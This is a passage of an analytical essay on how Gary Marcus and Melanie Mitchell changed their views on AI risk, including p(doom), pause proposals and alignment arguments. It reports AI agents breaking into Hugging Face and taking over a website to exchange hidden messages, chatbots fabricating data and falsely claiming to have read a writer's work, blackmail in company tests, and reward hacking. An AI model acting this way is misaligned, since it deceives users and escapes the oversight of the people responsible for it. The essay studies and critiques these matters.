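Marcus's next book, published in September 2024, is mostly about companies and governments. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he told Hendrix (2024) that he had generally liked technology until ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular and companies saw how much money they might make. He compared two decisions by Microsoft. In 2016 the company withdrew its chatbot Tay within 12 hours after users got it to repeat Nazi slogans. In 2023, after its new chatbot told Kevin Roose to leave his wife, Microsoft patched the product and continued with it.

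Marcus thought the harms in the book had already arrived or soon would. An excerpt in Fortune, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), mentions political misinformation, cybercrime and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. In the interview with Hendrix, Marcus added biased hiring software, fake nude pictures of teenage girls, defamation, and the use of artists' work without payment. He called these negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that a business imposes on other people, and compared AI companies to factories that once dumped chemicals in the water.

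Marcus argued that companies would not restrain themselves, both because of money and because they had "no idea what to do about it". When a user asks an image generator for an Italian plumber, for example, it may draw Mario, the Nintendo character. The generator breaks a vast amount of material into little pieces and reassembles them in statistically probable ways, so it can't show where the pieces came from. The company then can't pay the right artist even if it wants to, and the user may not realize that the picture is a copy. If Marcus is right about this, better executives wouldn't be enough, because somebody would also have to build a different kind of AI.

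He made about eleven policy proposals to limit the harm and encourage that different kind of AI. He wanted protection for personal data, disclosure of what companies train their systems on, liability for damage, independent oversight, and tests of risks and benefits before a wide release. He also wanted tax incentives for socially useful AI and public money for research that the industry neglects. He thought the most important measure was a permanent agency with its own experts. He told Hendrix that senators leave the study of each new drug's trial data to the Food and Drug Administration. He also suggested that people boycott generative AI until companies paid artists and dealt with discrimination, though he doubted that enough people would join.

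In the Fortune excerpt, Marcus accused companies of pretending to be close to an AI so powerful that it is about to kill everyone, and added, "Really, I assure you, it's not." He was denying only that the danger was imminent. He told Hendrix that he couldn't call an AI takeover impossible and thought it good that some people studied it, but that such scenarios were "not our pressing concerns".

Marcus argued that companies' talk of doom shouldn't be trusted, because it makes their products sound smarter than they are, which raises share prices, and draws attention away from problems they can't solve, such as misinformation. He noted that dozens of technology leaders had signed the extinction statement, but none of them seemed to have slowed down. This is fair evidence about how seriously executives took their own words, but like Bender's charge, it doesn't show whether the danger is real,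 and it doesn't apply to signatories like Hinton. In the same excerpt, Marcus cited Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as experts who disagreed with LeCun about the harm that open-source AI might do.

He also objected that no company had described a plausible way for doom to happen soon, a complaint he had made to AFP a year earlier. This objection has more to do with whether the danger is real. Less than a year after repeating it, he described a scenario of his own.

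### From under 1 percent to 3

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, about whether p(doom) is near 50 percent or under 1 percent. Shapira believes there is a roughly 50 percent chance that advanced AI will kill all of humanity within our lifetimes, according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. Marcus argued for the lower figure. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he recalled that he had thought catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are remarkably resourceful. He had argued that a homemade biological weapon might do a lot of damage, but that people would stop it long before everyone was dead.

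Both men were talking about human extinction, so their figures are easier to compare than most. But existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control, and Marcus's reasons don't cover that. Genetic diversity might help some people survive a machine attack, but it wouldn't help the survivors get rid of the machines. Someone who feared permanent subjection more than death could agree with everything Marcus said and still have a high p(doom).

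Events in July changed Marcus's mind about extinction. He listed eleven things that might be needed "to really screw up the planet". Nine describe a very powerful person with global reach, who has influence over what people read, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a physical presence in much of the world, and a desire for military contracts. This person is also impulsive, disregards conventional norms, and feels malice toward humanity or at least a reckless indifference. Only two items concern the technology: an AI that is "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)", and poor control over it. Marcus had realized that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, already fit the description.

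The first thing that frightened Marcus was a remark Musk made on 9 July, when he presented Grok 4. Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Marcus found it terrifying that Musk, who had compared building AI to summoning a demon in 2014, now seemed only mildly concerned while hoping to build tens of billions of robots.

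The second was Grok's behavior. It praised Hitler and produced sexually violent text, and xAI spent days trying to stop it. xAI said a handful of small changes had caused the trouble, and Marcus inferred that the company was aligning its system by trial and error. Musk proposed training the next version on more carefully chosen material. Marcus found that frightening in a different way, because Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a question, even one about pizza.

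Marcus also thought xAI had ignored the industry's convention of testing a model for dangerous behavior before releasing it and publishing a report on the findings. An employee of Anthropic, a competitor, complained that xAI had not done this, and Marcus concluded that the company had either skipped the tests or done them badly. While he was drafting the essay, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. He thought this brought an unreliable system closer to weapons and that the United States had almost no law to prevent it. He called for liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties.

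Marcus put his new p(doom) at "maybe 3%", a figure he did not calculate from his list. He did not go higher because he thought that there was almost no chance Musk would get a billion robots into the world within the decade, that Musk was losing political influence, and that Grok was a long way from AGI. He added that most people in the industry still had a higher p(doom) than he did.

Marcus doesn't make it entirely clear what the 3 percent measures. The essay opens with the chance that humans "literally go extinct", but in the last sentence he warns of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a much milder outcome. He probably means extinction in both his old and new estimates, since he compares them. If so, he had at least tripled his estimate of the risk, and even a 3 percent chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

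This is Marcus's clearest revision, and improvements in the machines had almost nothing to do with it. He raised his estimate of the likelihood of extinction because of what he had learned about one company and its owner. The new scenario also combines two dangers he had mostly kept apart. In 2023 he had feared criminals who misuse AI on purpose. Now he imagined a reckless man spreading an AI he can't control, which then does something that perhaps nobody intended. Because the estimate depends so heavily on one man, it could fall again if that man lost his influence, which Marcus thought was already happening.

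### Doom, dystopia and a boycott

At an Axios conference in December 2025, Marcus widened the charge from xAI to the technology itself. "The...problem with LLMs is you can't really align them," he said, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Models can hallucinate, or make things up, even when a developer instructs them not to, and Marcus thought an instruction not to harm people would fail in the same way. He blamed the models' lack of a world model, an internal account of what the world is like and how it works. He called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI because they let people think about what living with it would be like. He had used the same phrase in March 2023.

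The claim about alignment wasn't quite new either, since Marcus had said much the same about toxic language in 2021. He is right that instructions to a language model don't guarantee anything, but "can't" is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. His July essay pointed out that most other leading models did not praise Hitler as Grok had unless users worked hard to make them do it. Developers can evidently make bad behavior rarer. Whether that is enough depends on what the system can do when it misbehaves.

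When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Marcus at first urged calm, saying that ordinary security practices could probably have prevented it. In *Pause OpenAI, now* (4 September 2026), he wrote that he was "freaked out" by OpenAI, though not by the prospect of AGI. The company had just released GPT-6 Astra, which does more of its reasoning without writing it down, so people have less to inspect for signs of trouble. He had also learned that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website to exchange messages, and that company officials had known for weeks without telling the public. He wanted Congress to investigate OpenAI and perhaps pause it, and suggested putting it under an outside manager, as courts do with failing firms.

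He also gave a probability of over 50 percent that OpenAI would be responsible for a major cyber incident within 12 months. The forecast runs until September 2027, and it will be hard to score because he didn't define "major". In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), written in late October, he described a wave of hacks that some were calling "Black October", but he did not attribute it to OpenAI.

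Five days after the essay on OpenAI, just as Jacob Coxon's warning was spreading, Marcus published *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). He wrote, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." A reader had proposed the term "p(dystopia)" in a comment on Marcus's July 2025 essay. He didn't mention the 3 percent, so it is unclear whether he still held to it. On extinction, he repeated the argument he had used against Shapira, that people are too diverse and too resilient for machines to kill them all. He was more worried about catastrophe. He thought that AI might help someone make a pathogen, that disinformation might start or escalate a war, and that hackers might destroy critical infrastructure, and he had seen no sign that anyone had these risks under control.

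Marcus asked for a pause on "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people can't trust or align with human values. He wanted developers to stop building it and connecting it to the internet until they had better answers, but he did not want a permanent ban, even on superintelligence. He had told the Senate what he wanted in 2023 and had come away optimistic, but Congress had since voted on nothing substantial. He now leaned toward a boycott as a last resort, and he proposed a deal with China to answer the objection that it would carry on alone. In 2024 he had proposed a boycott mainly for the sake of artists and victims of discrimination, so his reasons had become much graver.

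The technical part of Marcus's case is less convincing. He wants AI to become deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, and he observes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own. But a search engine has little opportunity to, because nobody gives it the tools. Determinism also doesn't make a system safe. A language model that always chose its most probable next word would be close to deterministic, and it could make the same mistake every time. The racing-game program that went round in circles would have been no better if its behaviour had been predictable.

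He returned to extinction the next day, in his reply to the television journalist Anderson Cooper. Marcus accepted that machines would presumably become superintelligent at some point, but he did not believe that they were trying to take over or would be soon. Even if superintelligent machines did try to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person, and he had never seen a sophisticated attempt. The best he knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he had reviewed in the *Times Literary Supplement*. He found its account of the extinction itself weak, and he thought that people who predict doom know nothing about war.

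They answer that someone playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. That is a good answer as long as both sides are playing the same game with similar pieces. Marcus argues that they wouldn't be, because people start with the territory, the power stations and the armies, and live everywhere. That advantage shrinks as people hand those things over to machines, a practice he complains about.

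He blamed the same people for making AI companies richer through a decade of warnings. In his view, investors put in billions more each time someone announced that AI would kill everyone, and the warnings produced no working solution to the alignment problem. He still gave warnings of his own, telling Fox Business in October that AI would cost human lives, and he dismissed self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks as inadequate (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

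### Can a skeptic be this afraid?

Marcus has been telling readers since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a dud, at least financially. It seems odd that he also warns it could help start a nuclear war. The objection is that systems as bad as he describes can't be so dangerous, so he must be wrong about either their quality or their danger.

He replies, as he did in March 2023, that harm depends on power and access as well as intelligence. His position is consistent. A bad driver is more dangerous than a good one, and more dangerous still in a truck. The essay *Slopworld 2035* describes an extreme case, in which AI that is dumber than people disempowers and destroys humanity because hype, greed and overconfidence lead people to rely on it. A reader of Marcus's July 2025 essay added another reason, which is that useful work needs a person to check the output, and this limits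 how much of it anyone can do, but a criminal can ignore the errors. A swindler whose program fails 99 times in 100 can still find ten thousand victims by sending a million messages, while an accountant couldn't use a program with that error rate to prepare tax returns.

This works well for fraud, propaganda and many kinds of hacking, where an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. It works much less well for pathogens, because each attempt takes materials, time and laboratory skill, and a terrorist who followed bad advice would mostly waste them. To fear that AI will help someone make a worse disease than COVID-19, Marcus has to believe that AI is, or soon will be, good at some very difficult science, which his fear of mediocre AI doesn't require.

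His financial skepticism is also in tension with his alarm, because mediocre AI is dangerous only if people keep using it. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), he pointed to falling share prices as signs of a bursting bubble and conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. An industry can lose money for years while many people use its products, so both of his warnings may be right for now. But if the bubble did burst and companies withdrew their systems, the risk from wide deployment would fall too.

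His view faced its hardest test a week later, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. He also stressed that Alpöge and Claude had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Few other fields have comparable resources. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an amazing feat that did not carry over to much else.

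Marcus may be right that mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check each step, but hacking shares some of that advantage. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt to break into a system has worked, so a machine can try many approaches and keep the ones that succeed. By his own reasoning, AI should improve quickly at one of the things he most fears. That supports his forecast of a major cyber incident, but it doesn't fit his claim that the problem is machines that are too unreliable rather than "too smart". A system that breaks into computers it was supposed to leave alone is both unreliable and highly competent at hacking.

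## Melanie Mitchell: the same verdict with new arguments

Melanie Mitchell finds many of the same faults in language models as Marcus does, but has never been as frightened by them. In 2019 she told readers not to fear superintelligent machines. She kept this view after ChatGPT appeared, arguing before an audience in Toronto in June 2023 that AI posed no existential threat. Two years later she agreed with researchers that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents, though she still regarded superintelligence as imaginary.

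Mitchell does not seem to have published a new edition of her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, or added an afterword. The author's note to an essay she published in June 2026 mentions neither, nor does her list of *Essays and Book Reviews*.

### Would a superintelligence lack common sense?

Mitchell's guide opens with the fears of her former supervisor, Douglas Hofstadter, but *Doubting the AI Mystics*, a 2019 review from the Washington Legal Foundation, describes it as a case for "AI sobriety". The review begins with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. In 2017 it played a hundred games against Stockfish 8, then among the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest, although it examined only 80,000 moves per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Mitchell argued that AI achieves such feats only where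 the rules are clear and success is easy to define. Those conditions hold in chess, but neither holds in bringing up a child or running a town.

Mitchell argued against the fear of extinction in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), a reply in the *New York Times* to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his new book, *Human Compatible*, Russell had warned that people might build a superintelligent machine and give it the wrong objective. In one of his examples, people tell a climate control system to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, and its solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

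Russell and Bostrom, whom Mitchell teasingly counted among the "superintelligentsia", seemed to her to imagine a machine that surpassed people at everything but remained literal-minded. She thought that such a machine was a contradiction, because Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence included "general wisdom and social skills". A machine with those skills, in her view, would surely know that people who ask for a better climate want to live in it.

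In her view, general intelligence can't be separated from other human traits in this way. People's reasoning is tied to their emotions, their desires and their sense of self, and she suspected that even their irrational biases help to make them generally intelligent. She expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". If it ever came, she argued, it would develop its goals by living among people rather than simply having an objective inserted into it, and its common sense and values would restrain how it pursued those goals. She conceded that she couldn't prove intelligence was inseparable from these human traits.

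She also doubted that a thinking machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. In 1979 Hofstadter had asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered, "perhaps not". People's neurons perform elaborate calculations, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people who can't add quickly use calculators, and a thinking machine could connect to one directly.

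Mitchell and Russell debated on a podcast in February 2021. The motion, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), was that the attempt to build true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that Mitchell said a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue goals that help or harm people, and that it seems very hard to write down everything people mean by "good" in a single objective. He illustrated this with the story of King Midas, as the Computing Community Consortium reported, and said that AI needed a new foundation, though nobody knew how long that would take or how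 much time was left.

According to the same account, the two may have meant different things by "intelligent." Russell meant the ability to steer the future flexibly toward many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and well disposed toward people. If so, she was right that a machine that destroys everything isn't intelligent in her sense, but that offers no protection against a machine that is intelligent in Russell's sense.

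She also assumed too quickly that a machine that knows what people want will want it too. A reader of the account observed that people can learn that their parents hoped they would want something different, and still want the same things as before. Similarly, the climate machine could understand that its makers wanted to survive and still pursue its original objective. To rule this out, Mitchell has to claim that a machine clever enough to understand human values will also adopt them. She claimed something like this in the *New York Times*, but the claim depends on the belief she admitted she couldn't prove.

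### Goals that nobody can insert

Mitchell treated the alignment problem more sympathetically in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. She began Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) by describing an old computer on which she had learned to program. If she mistyped a command, she could type "DWIM" ("Do What I Mean"), and the computer would try to work out what she had wanted. Modern machines often do something other than what people intended. One programmer, tired of his robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture, set up a system that rewarded it for speed and punished it whenever its front bumper hit something, and the robot learned to drive backward.

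She then set out the two theses from which Bostrom derives the danger. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that an intelligent agent will try to survive, improve itself and acquire resources, as long as doing so helps it achieve its goal. She accepted that people would reach Russell's conclusion if they believed that humans could give a superintelligent machine any goal and that the machine would do anything to achieve it.

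Mitchell wrote that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supported the idea of an intelligence that has no goals until someone supplies them. Human goals grow out of a person's upbringing and culture, and she thought it much more likely that a general AI's goals would too.

People are weaker evidence for this than she suggests. Many highly intelligent people have grown up in human society, understood those around them very well, and still pursued monstrous goals. Humans are also only one case, so they can't refute a thesis about what is possible in principle.

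If nobody could insert a goal into a machine, engineers couldn't give it a harmless one and would have to wait to see what goals it developed. That makes a machine like the one Mitchell describes harder to align than Russell's climate system, whose makers at least choose the objective.

Many alignment researchers had hopes for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behavior instead of being given an objective to maximize. Researchers had taught robots to do backflips by showing people short clips of several attempts and letting them choose the best. Mitchell doubted that such methods would extend to kindness or honesty. People want a truthful assistant, for example, but they also want it to protect their privacy, avoid insulting anyone and keep people safe, and no one can list all the situations in which these matter more than the truth.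 Companies were already using similar comparisons to train chatbots, and in 2025 she blamed that training for some of the chatbots' lies.

Russell had argued that when to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. Mitchell replied that people can't even define the alignment problem without a better understanding of intelligence, and that solving it will require a broad scientific theory. If she is right, the work will take longer than Russell's colleagues hope, which by Russell's reasoning is grounds for starting sooner.

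### The letter she wouldn't sign

In late March 2023 Chris Murphy, a US senator whom Mitchell had long admired, tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. She replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), a post in her newsletter, she explained that training had produced a statistical model of a great deal of text, much of it about chemistry, and that the chatbot hadn't decided to teach itself anything. Murphy complained that experts were trying to bully politicians away from regulating technology, which upset Mitchell because she strongly favored making technology companies more open and accountable.

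She heard about the pause letter the next day. She agreed with the signatories that researchers should concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent, but the mix of "reasonableness and breathless hype" was too much for her, and she didn't sign. One of her objections was to the evidence the drafters cited for their claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It was a paper on GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, whom she considered hardly unbiased. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI had access to that version of the model or the data behind it, so nobody else could repeat the experiments.

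Mitchell also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which she called a serious overstatement. People readily see intentions in anything that writes fluent English, and a chatbot that says "I" and talks about its feelings encourages this. She agreed most with Emily Bender and her coauthors, who had argued in response to the letter that such language leads people to trust the systems too much and to hold them responsible instead of the companies that build them.

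These are good objections to how the drafters wrote the letter, but not to what they asked for. If outsiders couldn't check what GPT-4 could do, they also couldn't check whether a more powerful successor was safe, which is a reason for the external audits the signatories wanted. The drafters could also have deleted the word "minds" without changing any of their requests.

Mitchell asked herself whether she was putting her head in the sand, like the people in the film *Don't Look Up* who deny that a comet is coming. She didn't think the question was simple. She wrote of her 2019 reply to Russell, "I still stand by my arguments", but added that only a better scientific understanding of intelligence could resolve the debate. In the meantime, she worried about biased systems, false information, mass-produced propaganda and companies that keep their methods secret. She wanted better public understanding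 of AI, independent tests, and government support for research into how the models work.

### The vote in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, Mitchell spoke to a larger audience at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who had helped lead the call for a pause, spoke in favor. Mitchell and Yann LeCun spoke against it.

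The two skeptics had different reasons. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, LeCun said that people would build machines of superhuman intelligence step by step, and he compared making them safe to making jet engines safe. Mitchell didn't expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. She said the existing systems were tools that didn't want anything and "have no agency of their own".

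She gave an example of how people come to believe otherwise. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 lied to a worker it hired to solve a captcha, a story Marcus had also used as a warning in March. Mitchell investigated and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A person had guided it with prompts, suggested the hiring site and typed everything in. The correction was useful in 2023 but is less comforting now that companies sell agents that can use the web without a person typing for them.

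Mitchell's other main argument came from her work on complex systems. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, asked her whether AI might be the last straw for a fragile world. She accepted that it could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies. But she thought complex societies are resilient as well as fragile, because layers of institutions and technology protect them against sudden shocks. Of the routes to extinction, she considered a bad actor with AI "the only plausible one", but she didn't believe in that either, because the attacker would have to get through all those layers. She was very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI.

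A resilient society, with many layers of protection, can absorb an earthquake more easily than an attack by terrorists, who look for gaps between the layers. A capable machine might look for them too. Griffiths also raised a slower danger, in which governments and companies hand one decision after another to AI because it gets better results, until people no longer decide anything important. Without a sudden shock, the layers of protection might never be triggered. Mitchell answered that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable enough for this. Her calm here depended on a forecast of what machines would be able to do, and such forecasts have gone out of date quickly.

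Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion that AI was an existential threat, and 33 percent opposed it. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 92 percent said they might change their minds. In the final tally, 64 percent still supported the motion and 36 percent opposed it, after an earlier count had shown 61 to 39. Munk Debates declared Mitchell and LeCun the winners because opinion had moved toward them, but the result is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The voting system had broken down, so people voted later by email, and nobody knows how many did. If 500 had replied, chance could have shifted the figures by about four points either way.

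Von Wendt, who called himself heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, thought that Mitchell had offered rules of thumb instead of arguments. She told the audience that people have always been afraid of technology, that fears of extinction were ungrounded speculation, and that they distracted people from harms AI was already causing. She also declined to put a number on the risk. Von Wendt is right about her point on distraction, since it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Her charge of speculation is harder to dismiss, because in June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark were reasoning largely about machines that didn't exist yet, and Bengio himself said that GPT-4 was not dangerous on its own.

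The most damaging criticism came from a reader of von Wendt's post. Mitchell had said that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. The reader thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to reply that such an AI would understand the goals but not care about them. Her argument had had that gap since 2019, and nobody on the stage made her address it.

### Lies without a liar

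Mitchell wrote seven columns for the journal *Science* between July 2023 and July 2025. The titles of the first, "How Do We Know How Smart AI Systems Are?", and a later one, "The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence", name her two main subjects. None of the titles mentions extinction or superintelligence.

She returned to metaphors in the TLS (2025), in a review of *These Strange New Minds* by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. Some researchers regard a language model as a kind of mind, and others as a cultural technology, a way to organize and share information, like a library or the internet. Summerfield proposes a duck test: if something swims and quacks like a duck, people should assume it probably is one. Mitchell replied that people are bad judges of anything that talks. In the 1960s many users of the chatbot Eliza believed it understood them deeply, though it only fitted their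 words into templates such as "Tell me more about X".

Mitchell treated whether any machine could ever have a mind and whether today's language models have one as separate questions, and Summerfield hadn't convinced her that today's models do. She described his chapter on doom as covering "more speculative, science fiction-like dangers" and called superintelligent AI "still imaginary".

Two months later she sounded more worried. In *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell (2025) describes a colleague who asked Anthropic's Claude to collect some data from a website. Claude wrote a program and returned perfectly formatted data, all of it made up. A writer asked ChatGPT which of her pieces to send to a literary agent, and it praised every one. When she asked whether it had read them, it insisted it had and quoted lines that appeared in none of them, before admitting that it had only pretended.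 Companies' own tests had found worse behavior, including blackmail.

Mitchell explained all this by how the models are trained, without supposing that they have desires. A model learns from a vast amount of human writing to produce whatever suits the role its prompt sets up. That is why it analyzes a company's finances better if the user tells it that it is a chief financial officer. If the prompt describes an AI that is about to be shut down, the model can draw on plenty of science fiction in which such an AI fights back. Companies then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that are polite, encouraging and in agreement with them, so the model learns to flatter, and sometimes to make things up when the truth would disappoint.

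Her account of flattery is close to what Russell had warned about. Companies wanted honest and helpful answers but rewarded the answers that people liked, and they got compliments and made-up data. The results were much milder than in his climate example, but the machines had still learned to pursue something other than what their makers intended. ChatGPT had learned enough about writers to produce praise that would please one, so the problem wasn't a lack of common sense.

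Mitchell had also stopped treating AI's lack of desires as reassuring. In 2023 she had offered it as a reason not to fear AI, but now she warned that misbehavior could do real damage whether it came from role-play or from flattery. She thought that companies' work on agents that act on their own might bring out more bad behavior and expose the systems to hackers. She counted herself among the researchers who consider these risks serious, and she cited a paper that argues against anyone developing fully autonomous AI agents. She wrote that people should always keep AI systems under their control and supervision, though she expected such a limit to conflict with companies' commercial interests and with the political mood in the United States.

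A rule against fully autonomous agents would go further than the pause letter in one respect, since it wouldn't lapse after six months. It would also be narrower, because companies could keep training more powerful models as long as people supervised what the models did.

Mitchell was still impatient with talk of superintelligence. When the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman warned that it was approaching and urged the United States and China to regulate AI together, she replied on 15 September 2025 in a post titled "Magical Thinking on AI". Friedman had relied heavily on comments by Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Friedman wrote of AI that taught itself new languages and of chatbots that pursued hidden agendas. Mitchell answered that training data could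 explain such examples, much as she had told Senator Murphy. Such an explanation doesn't make the behavior harmless, as she had pointed out in July.

### Kiwis, rulers and a clever horse

In June 2026 Mitchell published *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a long essay in The Yale Review on what language models can and can't do. The journal chose the title, so the subtitle's reference to "dangerous unknowns" isn't a sign of new alarm. Mitchell told her newsletter's readers in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* (2026) that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

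She still thought the models lacked something important, since they had no bodies, no curiosity and no concern for the consequences of their actions. But she granted that they had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing scientific problems. She now put much of her effort into arguing that researchers didn't know how to measure what the models could do.

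The Yale Review essay gives several examples. In a school arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small ones make no difference to the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that its training data included the earlier ones. An image program that seemed good at spotting malignant skin lesions had partly learned to spot rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

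Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, she told the story of Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping its hoof. Many scientists believed Hans could count. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed if it couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching people's faces for an unconscious signal to stop. Mitchell wants AI researchers to run controls like Pfungst's, vary their test questions, repeat one another's experiments and study failures closely.

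This is excellent advice, but it gives no particular reason for calm, because a bad test can also make a machine look weaker than it is. Mitchell accepts this in principle. She distinguishes what someone can do from what they manage to show, and mentions people who could solve a problem but freeze. In one of her own examples, she asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It couldn't, but it assured her that the picture contained no elephant. In his and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and couldn't see the picture. Its false assurance was therefore poor evidence of how well it understood the request.

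An AI system with uneven abilities can also be dangerous where it is strong. One that fails at simple counting could still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

Mitchell's argument about jobs has held up better. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since within five years AI would obviously do better. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell explains that researchers test AI on separate tasks, such as interpreting a scan, while people in most jobs must connect many tasks and adapt to whatever comes up. But that argument is about how fast AI will replace workers, and someone using AI to do harm may need help with only one or two difficult tasks.

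### The "rogue" agent as a metaphor

In the Yale Review essay, Mitchell traces much of the confusion about AI to its name. In the 1950s John McCarthy wanted to call the new field "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". McCarthy's term won, and people have thought of the machines as individual minds ever since. The alternative is to see AI as a cultural and social technology, like writing, markets or bureaucracy, which lets people draw on what others have learned and coordinate on a large scale. Such technologies transform societies gradually, which is why some scholars call AI a "normal technology".

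She argues that the choice of metaphor has practical effects. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks and creates new knowledge. He could not make that defense if he compared AI to a library. Similarly, people who think of AI as a tool may want to regulate it like medical devices or cars. Those who imagine an agent that may go "rogue", with "a humanlike impetus for power", will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power companies may use for training.

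Mitchell is right that a metaphor can mislead lawmakers, but here she treats the rogue agent only as a metaphor and doesn't ask whether one could exist, which better terminology won't settle. People can also fear such an agent without assuming it has humanlike drives. The instrumental convergence thesis, which she had explained accurately in 2022, holds that a machine seeks power because power is useful for whatever else it is trying to do. The OpenAI agents that alarmed Marcus broke into another company's computers during a test, which is hard to explain by comparing AI to a library.

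Viewing AI as a normal technology is also only partly reassuring. New technologies usually spread slowly because organizations take years to change how they work, which should give societies time to deal with lost jobs or bad medical software. But someone who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt the technology.

### Less certain, still not afraid

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI so far. Her host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded her that about five years earlier she had said machines didn't seem able to transfer their brilliance outside the domain they had trained on. She replied that the new models train on everything, so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. That is a reasonable answer, but it also means that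 the weakness she had pointed to held AI back much less than she expected.

She was less definite about the future than in 2019. She wondered whether success in pure mathematics meant that the machines were on their way to taking over everything, or would lead nowhere in particular, like Deep Blue's victory at chess. She leaned toward the second, because most sciences have few questions as well defined as a mathematician's. She mentioned that her son, who is studying for a doctorate in machine learning, is nervous that AI will soon do all the research in his field and keep improving itself. In 2019 she had dismissed the idea of a machine that increases its own cognitive power as speculation. This time she said she would be worried too at his age, and that she didn't know whether she would think the same as he does.

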